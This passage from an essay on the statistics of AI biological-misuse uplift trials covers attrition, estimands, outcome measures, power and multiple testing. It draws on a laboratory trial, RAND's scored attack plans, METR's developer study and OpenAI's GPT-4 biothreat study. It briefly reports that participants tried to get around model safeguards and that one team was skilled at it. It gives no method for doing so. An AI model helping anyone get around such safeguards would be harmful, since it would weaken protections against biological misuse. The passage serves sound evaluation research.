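The per-protocol result for cell culture deserves less weight than the full one, because people chose whether to keep coming and the AI may have influenced that choice. *Checklist for the qualitative evaluation of clinical studies* warns that per-protocol analysis can produce false positives when patients leave because a treatment isn't working, since those who stay are the ones it seems to help. In an uplift trial, it could also understate the AI's benefit, because people without AI may be more likely to quit when they are failing, which would make the remaining control participants look unusually good.

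The published averages allow a rough check of whether similar people left each arm. On the 30-point survey of biology experience, the AI arm averaged 5.0 in the full set and 4.6 in the per-protocol set, while the control arm averaged 4.4 and 4.3. These averages imply that the people excluded from the AI arm averaged about 7, and those excluded from the control arm about 5. The people lost from the AI arm may therefore have been slightly more experienced. But only about 20 of the 25 seem to have completed the survey, so the difference could easily be chance, and prior experience didn't predict success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.02).

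Participants averaged 37 sessions and those in the per-protocol set averaged 38.9, which implies that the 25 excluded people attended about 27 on average. So most of them did not give up in the first week.

### Each analysis answers a different question

An estimand is an exact statement of the effect to be estimated, including how dropout and rule-breaking are handled. Hong and colleagues followed a 2019 guideline for drug trials, ICH E9 (R1), which asks researchers to define this before they analyse the data. The main options for an uplift trial are:

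| Effect to be estimated | What happens to people who leave |
|---|---|
| Effect of being offered AI, whatever people then do ("treatment policy") | They stay in their arm, with whatever result they achieved |
| Effect on succeeding without leaving ("composite") | They count as failures |
| Effect if nobody had left ("hypothetical") | The analysis estimates what they would have achieved |
| Effect on people who would stay in either arm ("principal stratum") | The analysis tries to exclude them and their counterparts in the other arm |

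The team chose the treatment policy option for its primary outcome and for success at each task. A participant who left without succeeding counted as a non-completer, but one who succeeded at cell culture before leaving still counted as a success at that task. This is why four of the 25 appear as successes. No results are missing under this definition, because the outcome was success in the laboratory within the eight weeks.

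A treatment policy estimate includes any effect that AI has on whether people stay. If nobody who left the invented trial had succeeded before leaving, the full set would show 44 successes out of 100 in the AI arm and 36 out of 100 in the control arm. The uplift would be 8 points even though the AI's advice helped nobody. That figure correctly describes the effect of access in that trial, because access changed who stayed, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the AI's advice.

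The team chose the hypothetical option for the time people took to succeed, so the AI arm's six-day lead in cell culture is an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had left. The method, called censoring, counts a person who leaves on day 20 as unsuccessful up to that day, then assumes that she would have had the same chance of success afterwards as the people who stayed. This overstates the performance of an arm that mainly loses people who were struggling.

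The hypothetical effect is attractive for research on misuse because someone with a dangerous project wouldn't abandon it over a clash between a summer job and the morning session. But people do give up on difficult projects, and AI may matter partly because it helps them through the frustrating parts. The full set is the better main analysis because it keeps the protection of random assignment, and an estimate for people who persist is a useful addition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also asks researchers to register any exclusions in advance, report the number and the reasons, and show the results with and without them.

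### When nobody knows how the leavers did

Many trials measure the outcome with a test at the end, which people who have left never take. The laboratory trial can illustrate how researchers deal with these missing results. If the team had no cell culture results for the 25 people, it would know only that 51 of 64 succeeded in the AI arm and 40 of 64 in the control arm.

Worst-case bounds cover every possibility. With success-or-failure outcomes, the extreme cases come from filling in the missing results with all successes or all failures, a step that *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) also describes. The AI looks worst if all 13 missing people in its arm failed and all 12 in the control arm succeeded:

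51/77 − 52/76 = 66.2% − 68.4% = −2.2 points.

It looks best if the reverse happened:

64/77 − 40/76 = 83.1% − 52.6% = +30.5 points.

This range is about 33 points wide, the sum of the shares missing from the two arms (16.9% + 15.8%). Recruiting more people wouldn't narrow it unless a smaller share of them left, and chance error adds further uncertainty. But the bounds need no assumption about why anyone left.

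These bounds can also make a result look more fragile than it is. The AI arm's lead would disappear only if at most one of its 13 missing people had succeeded and at least 11 of the 12 missing from the control arm had. Most readers would find that hard to believe. A tipping-point analysis, which reports how extreme the missing results would have to be to erase the lead, is often more helpful than the bounds alone. For the primary outcome, however, the bounds would run from −17.2 to +15.5 points. With 25 results missing and only nine known completers, the missing people could easily determine which arm did better.

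In 2009 the economist David Lee proposed a way to get narrower bounds by estimating the effect only for people who would stay in the trial whichever arm they were in. As *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) sets out, the method assumes random assignment and monotonicity, which means that being in the AI arm can change people's decision to stay in only one direction, so if it keeps some people in the trial, it must not drive anyone out.

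Suppose each arm starts with 100 people. In the AI arm, 90 stay and 60 of them succeed. In the control arm, 80 stay and 44 of them succeed (55%). Under monotonicity, the 80 who stayed without AI would also have stayed with it, so about 10 of the 90 in the AI arm stayed only because they had AI. We can't tell which 10, but if they all succeeded, 50 of the other 80 did (62.5%), and if they all failed, 60 of the other 80 succeeded (75%). The effect on people who would stay whichever arm they were in is therefore between 7.5 and 20 percentage points. Worst-case bounds for the same trial would run from −4 to +26 points.

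Lee's method gives a range of only 16.4 to 17.7 points for cell culture in the laboratory trial, before allowing for chance. The range is so narrow because the arms kept almost the same share of people (83.1% with AI and 84.2% without), so the method removes less than one person. But this precision depends entirely on monotonicity. The example with strong and weak students violates monotonicity because the AI caused weak students to drop out and strong ones to stay. Both arms lost 20 people, so the method would remove nobody and return the false uplift of 10 points as an exact answer.

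In *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, Okamoto (2023) notes that it is sometimes unclear whether monotonicity holds, and that the bounds are often wide even when it does. Monotonicity is doubtful for novices using a chatbot, because good advice could keep one person going while bad advice makes another give up.

In multiple imputation, researchers fit a statistical model to the results they have, use it to replace each missing result with a random draw, and repeat this many times. They analyse each completed dataset and combine the answers, so the final interval reflects uncertainty about the missing results. The usual version assumes that results are missing at random, meaning that people who left would have done as well as people who stayed and had the same recorded characteristics.

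The laboratory trial's results give some idea of how wrong predictions about missing people can be. A model that knew only each person's arm would predict success for about 80% of the missing people in the AI arm and 62.5% of those in the control arm, or about 18 of the 25 in total, but only four had succeeded. The comparison is a little unfair because the model predicts what people would have done if they had stayed, which nobody knows. A better model would also use each person's attendance and the number of rounds of cell growth they had completed before leaving.

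Hazewinkel, Tilling and colleagues (2023), in *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout*, point out that no statistical test can show whether results are missing at random. If they are not, both imputation and leaving people out can give biased answers. Researchers who use imputation should therefore also show how the result changes if the people who dropped out did worse than the model predicts.

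### Developers who refuse to work without AI

None of these methods can account for people who never join. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described this problem in a trial of open-source software developers with a median of ten years' experience. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

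METR's earlier trial, in the first half of 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). Its new trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were an estimated 4% faster (interval 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers the new figures an unreliable guide to the real effect, mainly because more developers were turning down the trial to avoid doing half their work without AI.

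Developers who did join also held tasks back. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If this developer had one such task and another that would take 9 hours with AI and 10 without, submitting only the second would make AI appear to save 10% of the time. Across both tasks, it would save 19 hours out of 30, or 63%.

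Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the tasks developers submit, but those tasks no longer represent their work. Some developers also did not finish tasks that METR assigned them to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. This is attrition in the strict sense, and it can bias even the comparison between submitted tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the recorded times for work without AI are too short and AI looks less useful than it is.

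METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. That is plausible, but it assumes that the gains are largest for the developers and tasks expected to benefit most from AI, and METR warns that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the dropout, although it believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

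METR was asking these expert developers to give up a tool in their daily work. Novices learning to grow cells are not used to doing that work with AI, so fewer of them are likely to refuse. But Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment, so their trial also included only people willing to risk eight weeks without AI. The problem may grow as students come to rely on chatbots. Most of the German apprentices in the earlier trial already used AI at school.

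METR is considering several changes. Giving everyone a fixed task, as the laboratory trial did, would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also reduce this selection, but METR expects it to deter even more developers from taking part and to make effects harder to detect. METR may also run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

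### Giving people a reason to stay

Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. Attendance was high for an eight-week study, but we can't tell how much the bonus contributed, because they offered it to everyone. Offering a bonus only to the control arm might keep more people in it, but the arms would then differ in pay as well as in access to AI. The extra money could also make control participants work harder.

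Someone who has given up on the tasks can still earn an attendance bonus by sitting through 35 sessions, and will remain in the per-protocol set. A large payment at the end can also pressure people who want to leave into staying. The laboratory trial's consent materials promised that participants could withdraw without penalty and keep their pay for the time they had spent. Several smaller bonuses spread over the study fit that promise better than one large one.

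Promising the control arm access to the AI after the trial works best if its members can't get the tool elsewhere, but most people can already open a chatbot on their phone. In a misuse study, the team may not be able to offer the same tool. The models in the laboratory trial, for example, had no safety classifiers, so participants could reasonably expect at most an ordinary subscription afterwards.

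Trials can also have everyone attend a week of sessions before random assignment, so that many of the people who would leave early do so before they can unbalance the arms. The results then apply only to people who completed that week. If someone leaves after assignment, the team can ask why and pay them to return for the final test, so that fewer missing results have to be estimated.

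## Choosing and scoring the outcome

After deciding whom to count, researchers have to decide what counts as success. In the 153-person laboratory trial, a novice who kept cells alive through two of the three required rounds of growth but lost them in the third would have counted as a failure, just like someone who never started. The success rates therefore don't reflect any help AI might have given her in getting that far.

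Researchers can choose between four main kinds of outcome, and each can miss something.

| Outcome | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of a whole task | Whether a person met the final criterion | Partial progress, near misses and speed |
| Milestones | Whether a person reached a named point along the way | Whether people who got there could finish |
| Time to success | How long a person took | Differences between people who never succeed |
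| Expert score of a written plan | How workable experts think the plan is | Whether anyone could carry it out |

Task completion is the outcome closest to what people worry about, because an unfinished virus can't infect anyone. It is the best primary outcome if a reasonable number of participants are likely to succeed. The other outcomes are most useful when very few participants succeed, or when researchers can't let anyone attempt the real task.

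### Floor and ceiling effects

When a task is so hard that almost everyone fails (a floor effect) or so easy that almost everyone succeeds (a ceiling effect), the trial arms have little room to differ. In this invented example, AI doubles the odds of success on every task.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
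| Very hard | 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| Moderate | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| Very easy | 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points |

A trial of 150 people would have a good chance of detecting the benefit only on the moderate task.

The laboratory trial's primary outcome was close to the floor, with about 6% of participants completing all three core tasks. Active Site says that success rates for individual tasks and subtasks were closer to 50%, which made differences easier to detect, although these outcomes are less direct proxies for completing the whole process. Among the core tasks, the 50% figure is roughly right only for cell culture. Success rates for molecular cloning and virus production were between 12% and 18%.

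If almost nobody in either arm can do a task (a floor effect), then AI has not made it feasible for most people like the participants in the time they had. But the result doesn't show how close participants came, or whether those with AI came closer.

### RAND's scored attack plans

Experts can score written plans when researchers can't let anyone carry them out, as in RAND's study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of researchers played malicious groups, and each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios.

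The main comparison covers 12 of the 15 teams. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from the summer of 2023 ("model A" for one team and "model B" for the other). The other three teams all had a model but different mixes of skills.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans for feasibility in their own field, from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored each plan independently, then met for two days. The experts who had given a plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, the others added their points, and everyone submitted a final score. In this procedure, called the Delphi method, experts revise their judgements after hearing each other's reasons.

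The team combined the two kinds of score into a viability score by taking their geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility).

The viability score penalises a plan that is strong in either biology or operations but weak in the other, which makes sense because an attack needs both. For example, one team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. The ordinary average would be 2.88, but the team's viability score was 2.37.

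Teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, and teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 points was not statistically significant (P = 0.64). The published team scores give an approximate 95% interval of −1.2 to 0.8 points, so the data are compatible with a model that improves plans by up to 0.8 points. Teams with model A scored 0.12 points higher than those with only the internet, and teams with model B scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was significant.

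None of the 15 plans reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory. If anyone could have tested the plans, both groups would probably have had a success rate of zero, which would have shown no difference between them. Experts scoring the plans can still distinguish a poor one from a terrible one, but the differences they find are between plans that would probably all have failed. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how far the models were from being able to help with such planning.

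The scores also depended on how the experts reached them. Scores fell by more than 0.50 points on average during the formal adjudication, over twice the difference between the groups. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team whose members were skilled at getting around models' safeguards. But this team finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, without the formal adjudication. If its score had fallen by the average amount, it would have been about 4.7, below the 5.11 of a team in the main comparison. Judging by the chat logs, the extra team also seems to have done well mainly because it read the academic literature carefully, rather than because of the model.

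A plan's score can also depend on things that have little to do with ability. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it scored lower than the other three internet-only teams. Both teams with a model beat it, but that may be due more to its first page than to the models. Asking participants whether the AI helped would not have been a better measure. One team with model B said it had got the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12.

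Walsh (2024) argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the study's limitations are serious enough that it should shape future research rather than settle the question. That seems right. The study is decent evidence that 2023 models did not greatly help capable teams, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

### Whether a better plan means a better chance of success

The experts judged only the planning, and Mouton and colleagues expect carrying out a plan to be harder than writing it. AI could improve a plan without giving anyone the skill to follow it. It could also help people fix problems while they carry out the plan, and a score for the original plan would not measure that help.

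Even if higher-scoring plans succeed more often, an extra point may raise the chance of success much more at one end of the scale than at the other. Suppose a plan that scores 3 has no chance of success, one that scores 4 has a 0.1% chance and one that scores 7 has a 10% chance. In one group, every plan scores 4. In another, three quarters score 3 and one quarter score 7. Both groups average 4, but the average chance of success is 0.1% in the first and 2.5% in the second. Researchers should therefore report how many plans passed a meaningful threshold as well as the average score.

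Researchers could use a harmless task to check whether plan scores predict success. Participants in a laboratory trial would write a plan in the first week, experts would score it, and the researchers would see whether people with higher-scoring plans succeeded more often. A strong relationship would make scored plans a more credible substitute for laboratory work, at least for similar tasks. If the relationship were weak, that would suggest that a study like RAND's mainly measures how well people write plans.

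### Milestones in the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues preregistered a milestone for each task. This table compares the share of all participants in each arm who reached the milestone with the share who fully succeeded.

| Task | Milestone, AI arm | Milestone, control arm | Full success, AI arm | Full success, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75% | 64% | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 29% | 24% | 16% | 18% |
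| Virus production | 13% | 13% | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 18% | 9% | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences in milestones was statistically significant. In molecular cloning, more people reached the milestone in the AI arm than in the control arm (22 against 18), but fewer of them went on to finish the task (12 against 14). This reversal could easily be chance, but it shows that a trial measuring only the milestone could give a different impression from one measuring only completion.

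In the AI arm, more people succeeded at virus production (14) than reached the milestone (10), so at least four succeeded without reaching it. The milestone measured how well an earlier stage had worked, and a participant could miss it and still produce enough virus. The team had also lowered the quantity of virus required for success, which may have widened the gap. A milestone is a good measure of progress only if nearly everyone who succeeds has reached it.

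### Time to success

Measuring time to success can reveal a benefit when success rates are similar. In micropipetting, the warm-up task, 82% of the AI arm and 78% of the control arm eventually succeeded. But half of the AI arm had succeeded after about two days, and half of the control arm after about three. A test of the whole pattern of success over time favoured the AI arm (one-sided P = 0.016), although the difference in average time was not significant (P = 0.36).

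The AI arm's six-day lead in cell culture is easy to misread because it is a difference in restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of days people spent without having succeeded, up to a limit of about 53 days. Hong and colleagues calculated this average as 33.3 days in the AI arm and 39.3 in the control arm (95% interval for the difference 1.0 to 11.1 days).

A person who stayed to the end without succeeding counts as 53 days, so an arm with more successes can have a lower average even if nobody works faster. If every successful participant in both arms had taken exactly 30 days, the AI arm's average would still have been about three days lower, because its success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher and each extra success would have reduced a participant's count by 23 days. The six-day difference therefore probably reflects both faster work and more successes.

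The median time to success shows a larger difference in the same data. Half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half of the control arm by day 45. The 14-day gap is wide partly because only 55% of the control arm ever succeeded, so it reached 50% very late. The other core tasks have no median time because fewer than half of each arm succeeded.

Participants could also work on several tasks at once, so a long time on one task may mean they were busy with another. Hong and colleagues therefore treat these times as a measure of overall efficiency rather than of speed at a particular task.

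The number of attempts is even harder to interpret. The median number needed to succeed at cell culture was three in the AI arm and four in the control arm, but these medians include only participants who succeeded, so randomisation no longer ensures that the two groups are comparable.

### How far participants got

To measure partial progress in more detail, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. For every step except the final one in molecular cloning, the share of participants who reached it was higher in the AI arm.

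The 21 leads amount to roughly a few independent pieces of evidence, because the steps are closely related. Everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the third, so an early lead tends to carry over to later steps. The same people also appear in all four tasks. If each step were a separate coin toss, the probability of one particular arm leading at 21 or more of them would be about 1 in 180,000, but that calculation overstates the evidence because it assumes the steps are independent.

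The team analysed progress with ordinal regression, a method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them. Getting from the second step to the third may be much easier than getting from the third to the fourth, so averaging the step numbers as if the steps were equally spaced would be misleading. The model instead uses the odds of getting at least as far as each step. In this invented example, AI doubles those odds at every step.

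| Furthest point reached | Control arm | Odds | AI arm | Odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least step 1 | 67% | 2 | 80% | 4 | 2 |
| At least step 2 | 33% | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Step 3, the end | 11% | 0.125 | 20% | 0.25 | 2 |

The model assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every step, so it can combine the evidence from all the steps into one estimate. In real data the ratios vary, and the estimate is a compromise between them. Using every step gets more information from a small trial than comparing final success alone.

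A single estimate for the whole task can hide an important change in the effect of AI between steps. In molecular cloning, the odds ratio was about 1.29 at the milestone and 0.82 for final success, so a single estimate combines the AI arm's early lead with its later deficit. Someone worried about misuse would care much more about the last step than about the early ones.

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian version of the model to each task to estimate the probability that AI improved progress, given the data and weak starting assumptions. The probabilities ranged from 81% to 96%. Unlike P values, they directly measure how likely a benefit is. Because the starting assumptions are so weak, the ends of this range correspond roughly to one-sided P values of 0.19 and 0.04, so the evidence is much weaker for some tasks than for others. The probabilities also don't show how large the benefit is.

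Some of the AI arm's lead in progress scores may come from steps that required little skill. Participants completed the first step by reporting that they had started, and another by requesting any materials, even the wrong ones, so a chatbot that quickly listed the wrong materials would still improve a person's score. In molecular cloning, people with AI submitted their first requests sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates.

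Hong and colleagues argue that progress matters even without final success, because people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible. The result suggests that AI helped people get started, but it is weaker evidence that AI would have helped them finish given more time.

### Optional and gated tasks

Participants first had to pass the warm-up or spend ten days trying. They could then choose what to work on, except that virus production was open only to those who had succeeded at cell culture. These rules can make AI look helpful or harmful at a task even if its advice on that task makes no difference.

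Suppose AI helps only with cell culture, where 69% of participants succeed with it and 55% without it. In both arms, 20% of those who pass then succeed at virus production. That is 13.8% of everyone in the AI arm and 11.0% of everyone in the control arm, so AI appears to raise success at virus production by a quarter even though it doesn't help with that task.

When participants choose which tasks to work on, AI can also appear to make them worse at a task when it hasn't. A participant whose cells are thriving may spend her remaining sessions on virus production and neglect molecular cloning, while someone whose cells keep dying may give up on them and work on cloning. AI that helps with cell culture could then lower success at cloning, even if it gives no bad advice about cloning.

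In both examples, the comparison correctly measures the effect of access to AI, but not the quality of its advice on each task. Researchers could measure that quality by giving each task its own fixed period and providing everyone with the correct outputs of the earlier tasks. This would make the trial less realistic, because a novice also has to manage time across a long project.

### A step that too many people passed

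The accuracy of a progress measure depends on how well each step is recorded. In molecular cloning, the original record of who had requested the correct materials was a poor measure of who knew what to use, because people passed this step if the right materials were among several options they requested. Someone who requested everything on the list would have passed.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked the AI arm's notebooks and found that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, including the four already recorded as wrong. Another four had used the right materials but the wrong method.

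| AI arm, molecular cloning | Original record | After checking notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Failed at choosing materials or method | 4 | 31 |
| Made a choice that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Failed at the hands-on stage | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on stage | 21% | 41% |

After the recount, the hands-on stage accounts for only 35% of the failures, down from 92% in the original record. If the other 31 people had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more people would have finished, roughly doubling the total. This estimate is optimistic for the same reason that the 41% is an upper estimate.

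Using the last attempt could also exaggerate the change. Suppose someone chose the right materials in the fifth week, failed at the bench work, decided the materials were wrong and switched to others. In the recount, this person counts as having chosen the wrong materials, although they first failed at the bench work.

The recount does not change the randomised comparison of success at molecular cloning, because the team judged success by checking the finished product. But it could change the progress analysis, because requesting the correct materials was one of the 22 steps.

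Rodriguez and colleagues describe recoding only the AI arm, so the recoding can't show whether AI made people better or worse at choosing. People in the control arm may also have requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Comparing the AI arm's corrected figure with the control arm's original figure would make AI look worse merely because researchers had checked one arm more strictly. A fair comparison would require the same check of both arms' notebooks, preferably by people who don't know whose notebook they are reading.

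The success rates at the hands-on stage would not be a randomised comparison, because AI can affect who reaches that stage. Suppose each arm has 40 able people and 60 weaker ones. Once they have the right materials, half of the able people and a tenth of the weaker ones succeed, with or without AI. AI only helps the weaker people choose the right materials.

| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
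| Able people who choose correctly | 30, of whom 15 succeed | 30, of whom 15 succeed |
| Weaker people who choose correctly | 10, of whom 1 succeeds | 40, of whom 4 succeed |
| Success among those who choose correctly | 16 of 40 (40%) | 19 of 70 (27%) |
| Success in the whole arm | 16 of 100 (16%) | 19 of 100 (19%) |

AI helps three more people succeed, but the success rate at the hands-on stage falls from 40% to 27%. A researcher who looked only at that rate would conclude that AI had made people worse at hands-on work.

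The recount is also a small, harmless test of whether a sound plan leads to success. All 29 people had chosen materials and a method that could work, so an expert scoring those choices on paper would have given them full marks, but 17 of them still failed.

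## Small samples, statistical power and multiple tests

Even with a well-chosen outcome, a trial provides little information if too few people take part or too few of them succeed. Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. It depends on the number of participants, the success rates in both arms and how strict the test is. Researchers have to guess the success rates before the trial starts, and in the 153-person laboratory trial they guessed much too high.

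### How many people a trial needs

For a trial that compares two success rates, the usual formula is

*n* per arm = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>power</sub>)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates the researchers expect in the two arms. The *z* values count standard errors. In a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645, because an AI with no effect produces an estimate more than 1.645 standard errors above zero only 5% of the time. For 90% power, *z*<sub>power</sub> is 1.282, because an estimate falls more than 1.282 standard errors below the true value 10% of the time. So if the true difference is 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors, the estimate will pass the threshold nine times out of ten. Standard errors shrink as *n* grows, and the formula finds the *n* that makes them small enough.

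Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete all three core tasks. The formula gives

8.57 × (0.153 + 0.241) / 0.216² ≈ 72 people per arm.

A common variant of the calculation uses the average of the two rates for the significance part and gives 75, the number in the plan. The team aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropout and enrolled 153, so recruitment was not the problem.

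| Assumption | Control arm | AI arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 |
| Forecasts from a companion study | 12.0% | 27.0% | 115 |
| AI doubles the rate observed in the control arm | 6.6% | 13.2% | about 350 |
| Cell culture, at the observed rates | 55.3% | 68.8% | about 215 |

The forecasts came from subject experts and from superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. These forecasts were more accurate than the plan, but they still put the control arm's success rate at nearly twice the actual figure. The trial would have needed about 700 people in total to detect a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power.

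The plan's 18.8% came from simulated success rates for each task. For the control arm, these were 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for molecular cloning and 42% for virus production. The team assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, which makes the chance of passing both

0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) = 32.1%.

Multiplying by 58.5% gives 18.8%. The cell culture figure was almost exactly right, since 55% of the control arm succeeded at it. But only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, so the errors were in the figures for those two harder tasks.

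Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need larger pilot studies to estimate these rates, or more time for participants to finish. The pilot would have to be quite large. If two out of 30 people completed the tasks, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 2% to 21%, which still includes the plan's 18.8%. Trials could also recruit in batches and recalculate the sample size after the first one, using only the combined success rate of both arms so that everyone stays blind to which arm is ahead.

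### What a non-significant result is worth

After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated its power using the 6.6% success rate they had observed in the control arm. They found about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean 12.3% of the AI arm succeeding, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would mean 17.4%.

These figures may be slightly too high. They are close to the 34% and 67% that the formula above gives for power, but that formula is for a z-test. The team used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter when successes are rare and probably had only about 25% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.

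Even at 36% power, the trial would miss a doubling of the odds 64% of the time. This is why "no significant difference" is such weak evidence of "no difference" here. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that AI has no effect and that it doubles the odds. A non-significant result has a probability of about 95% in the first case and 64% in the second. Afterwards, the reader should put the probability of no effect at

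0.95 / (0.95 + 0.64) = 60%,

up from 50%. If the trial had really had 90% power to detect the doubling, the same result would have raised it to 90%.

The numbers are slightly more informative than the words "not significant", because the AI arm had four completers and the control arm had five. A reader who took this into account would end up about 70% confident that AI didn't help, which is still far from knowing it.

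### Why significant results from small trials are too big

Low power also means that a small trial's positive results tend to exaggerate the effect. The standard error for cell culture was about 7.8 percentage points, so a one-sided test would need an estimate above 1.645 × 7.8 = 12.8 points to be significant. If the true effect is 10 points, every significant estimate is too high.

| True effect | Chance of a significant result | Average estimate when significant | Exaggeration |
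|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16% | 17 points | 3.4 times |
| 10 points | 36% | 18 points | 1.8 times |
| 15 points | 61% | 20 points | 1.3 times |
| 23 points | 90% | 24 points | 1.1 times |

Statistically significant results from small trials tend to exaggerate the true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The exaggeration would have been severe for the primary outcome. With five completers in the control arm, the AI arm needed at least 13 for a significant result, so the smallest significant risk ratio was about 2.6. If AI really increased people's chances of completion by half (a risk ratio of 1.5), the result would have been either non-significant or a large overestimate.

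The exaggeration comes from selecting results because they are significant. Errors in both directions would average out if researchers published every trial and readers paid attention to all of them, but people tend to quote the significant ones. In the laboratory trial, the cell culture result was significant only among participants who followed the attendance rules, where the estimate was 17.2 points instead of 13.6. Someone who quotes that result because it is significant therefore also quotes the larger estimate.

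A team that uses a large effect from a small pilot as the expected effect in the sample size formula will recruit too few people for the main trial.

### Teams, classes and repeated answers

The formula assumes that each participant provides independent evidence, but people who work together don't. In RAND's study of attack plans, each team wrote one plan, so the main comparison had a sample of 12, however many people were in the teams.

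If each team member gets a separate score, the effective sample is somewhere between the number of teams and the number of people:

effective sample = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *N* is the number of people, *m* is the team size and *ρ* is the correlation between teammates' results. Suppose 150 people work in teams of three. The effective sample is 150 if teammates' results are unrelated, 75 if the correlation is 0.5, and 50 if teammates always succeed or fail together. A trial that needs 72 people per arm when they work alone would need 144 per arm in teams of three with a correlation of 0.5.

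Larger groups can reduce the effective sample more, even when their members are less alike. With ten classes of 15 students and a correlation of only 0.1 within each class, the effective sample is 150 / 2.4, about 63. Teams may still be the right choice if the concern is a group of attackers, but the trial then needs more people.

The same problem arises when one person answers many questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work. They answered some questions with AI and others without it, so differences in their general ability largely cancel out, but differences in how much AI helps each person remain. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people, the standard error of the average benefit is at least 10 / √10 = 3.2 points, however many questions each person answers. Estimating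 the benefit for novices in general more precisely requires more people, because extra questions only improve the estimate for those ten.

### OpenAI's study of 100 people

A trial with plenty of data can still have problems if the researchers divide the data into many small comparisons. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The team randomly assigned half of the experts and half of the students to use only the internet, and the rest to use the internet and GPT-4, so each of the four groups had 25 people.

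Each participant did five written research tasks, covering the stages of creating a biological threat from idea to release. Experts scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which arm it came from. The team also recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found each task.

With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts' larger gains could therefore come from their expertise or from using a version that didn't refuse.

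OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. That conclusion depends on how it corrected for multiple tests.

### Correcting for multiple tests

If an AI has no effect, a single test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With *k* independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>. The Bonferroni correction keeps this probability at 5% or less by dividing the significance threshold by *k*.

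| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 |

OpenAI tested each of five measures on each of five tasks in both groups, for a total of 50 tests. Correcting for that many tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.001. With 25 people in each arm and a true effect of half a standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), an uncorrected test has roughly a 55% chance of detecting the effect. At a threshold of 0.001, the chance is below 10%.

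OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so not corrected for multiple tests. It doesn't specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

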